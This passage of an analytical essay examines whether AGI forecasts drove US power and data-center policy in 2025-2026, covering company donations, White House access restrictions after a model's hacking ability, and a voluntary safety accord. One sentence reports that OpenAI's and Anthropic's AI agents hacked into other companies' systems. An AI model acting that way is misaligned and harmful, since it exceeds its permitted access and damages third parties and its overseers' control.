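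The companies' behavior is better evidence against AI Now's version, at least on electricity, because companies that thought AGI was their best argument for power would have used it more. Anthropic dropped its forecast from the July report, which contained its most detailed requests for power, and OpenAI never gave a date for AGI in its 2024 and 2025 policy documents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying that the term wasn't useful (Goldman 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*).

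The companies also had ways to gain access to officials that did not depend on any argument. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). AI executives and investors were among its largest individual donors that year. The donations don't show what the companies got in return, but public filings were only one channel of influence.

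### The White House changes its mind in 2026

In January 2026, the administration was still campaigning against AI regulation, and Democrats criticized Kratsios for it at a House hearing on January 14 (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). By May, Platformer reported, officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, an idea they had mocked when the Biden administration pursued it.

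The reason was Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability led the White House to oppose Anthropic's plan to expand access to it from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their own models for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. Sacks's recent departure as the White House's AI czar may also have mattered.

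In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, citing a CNBC report, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the government to approve which partners got their most sensitive models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

These restrictions are much better evidence of belief than anything officials said in 2025, because officials imposed them even though they held back American companies' products. Officials were also trying to get Mythos into more agencies while defending in court their decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. But they had come to believe in the capabilities of a model that already existed. Anthropic had predicted in March 2025 that AI's cyber and biological capabilities would advance dramatically within two to four years, and had asked for more government testing on that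 basis. Officials were slow to act on that prediction, but moved quickly once they had seen the capability.

The change also came too late to explain the power measures. Trump had signed his permitting order nine or ten months earlier, and Wright had sent his proposal to FERC the previous October. FERC issued its orders in June 2026, after Mythos, but they resulted from Wright's proposal. The new concern did involve infrastructure in one respect, because the White House said it was worried that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve both government users of Mythos and everyone else, which Anthropic denied. That concern is a reason to build data centers for running powerful models, but officials are not known to have based a power measure on it.

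On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, outside auditors and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks, still advising Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

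The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. Researchers generally use the word for AI far beyond human ability, but Trump applied it to the whole technology, including the tools agencies already had. He had earlier complained that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake". So although the order announced "a new era of Super Intelligence", it did not necessarily endorse the companies' forecasts.

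Trump also repeated his support for building data centers quickly. When a reporter asked whether this might hurt Republicans in the midterm elections, he said that technology companies would work to make communities "happy" about the construction. He did not answer that superintelligence had arrived and the country needed the power to run it.
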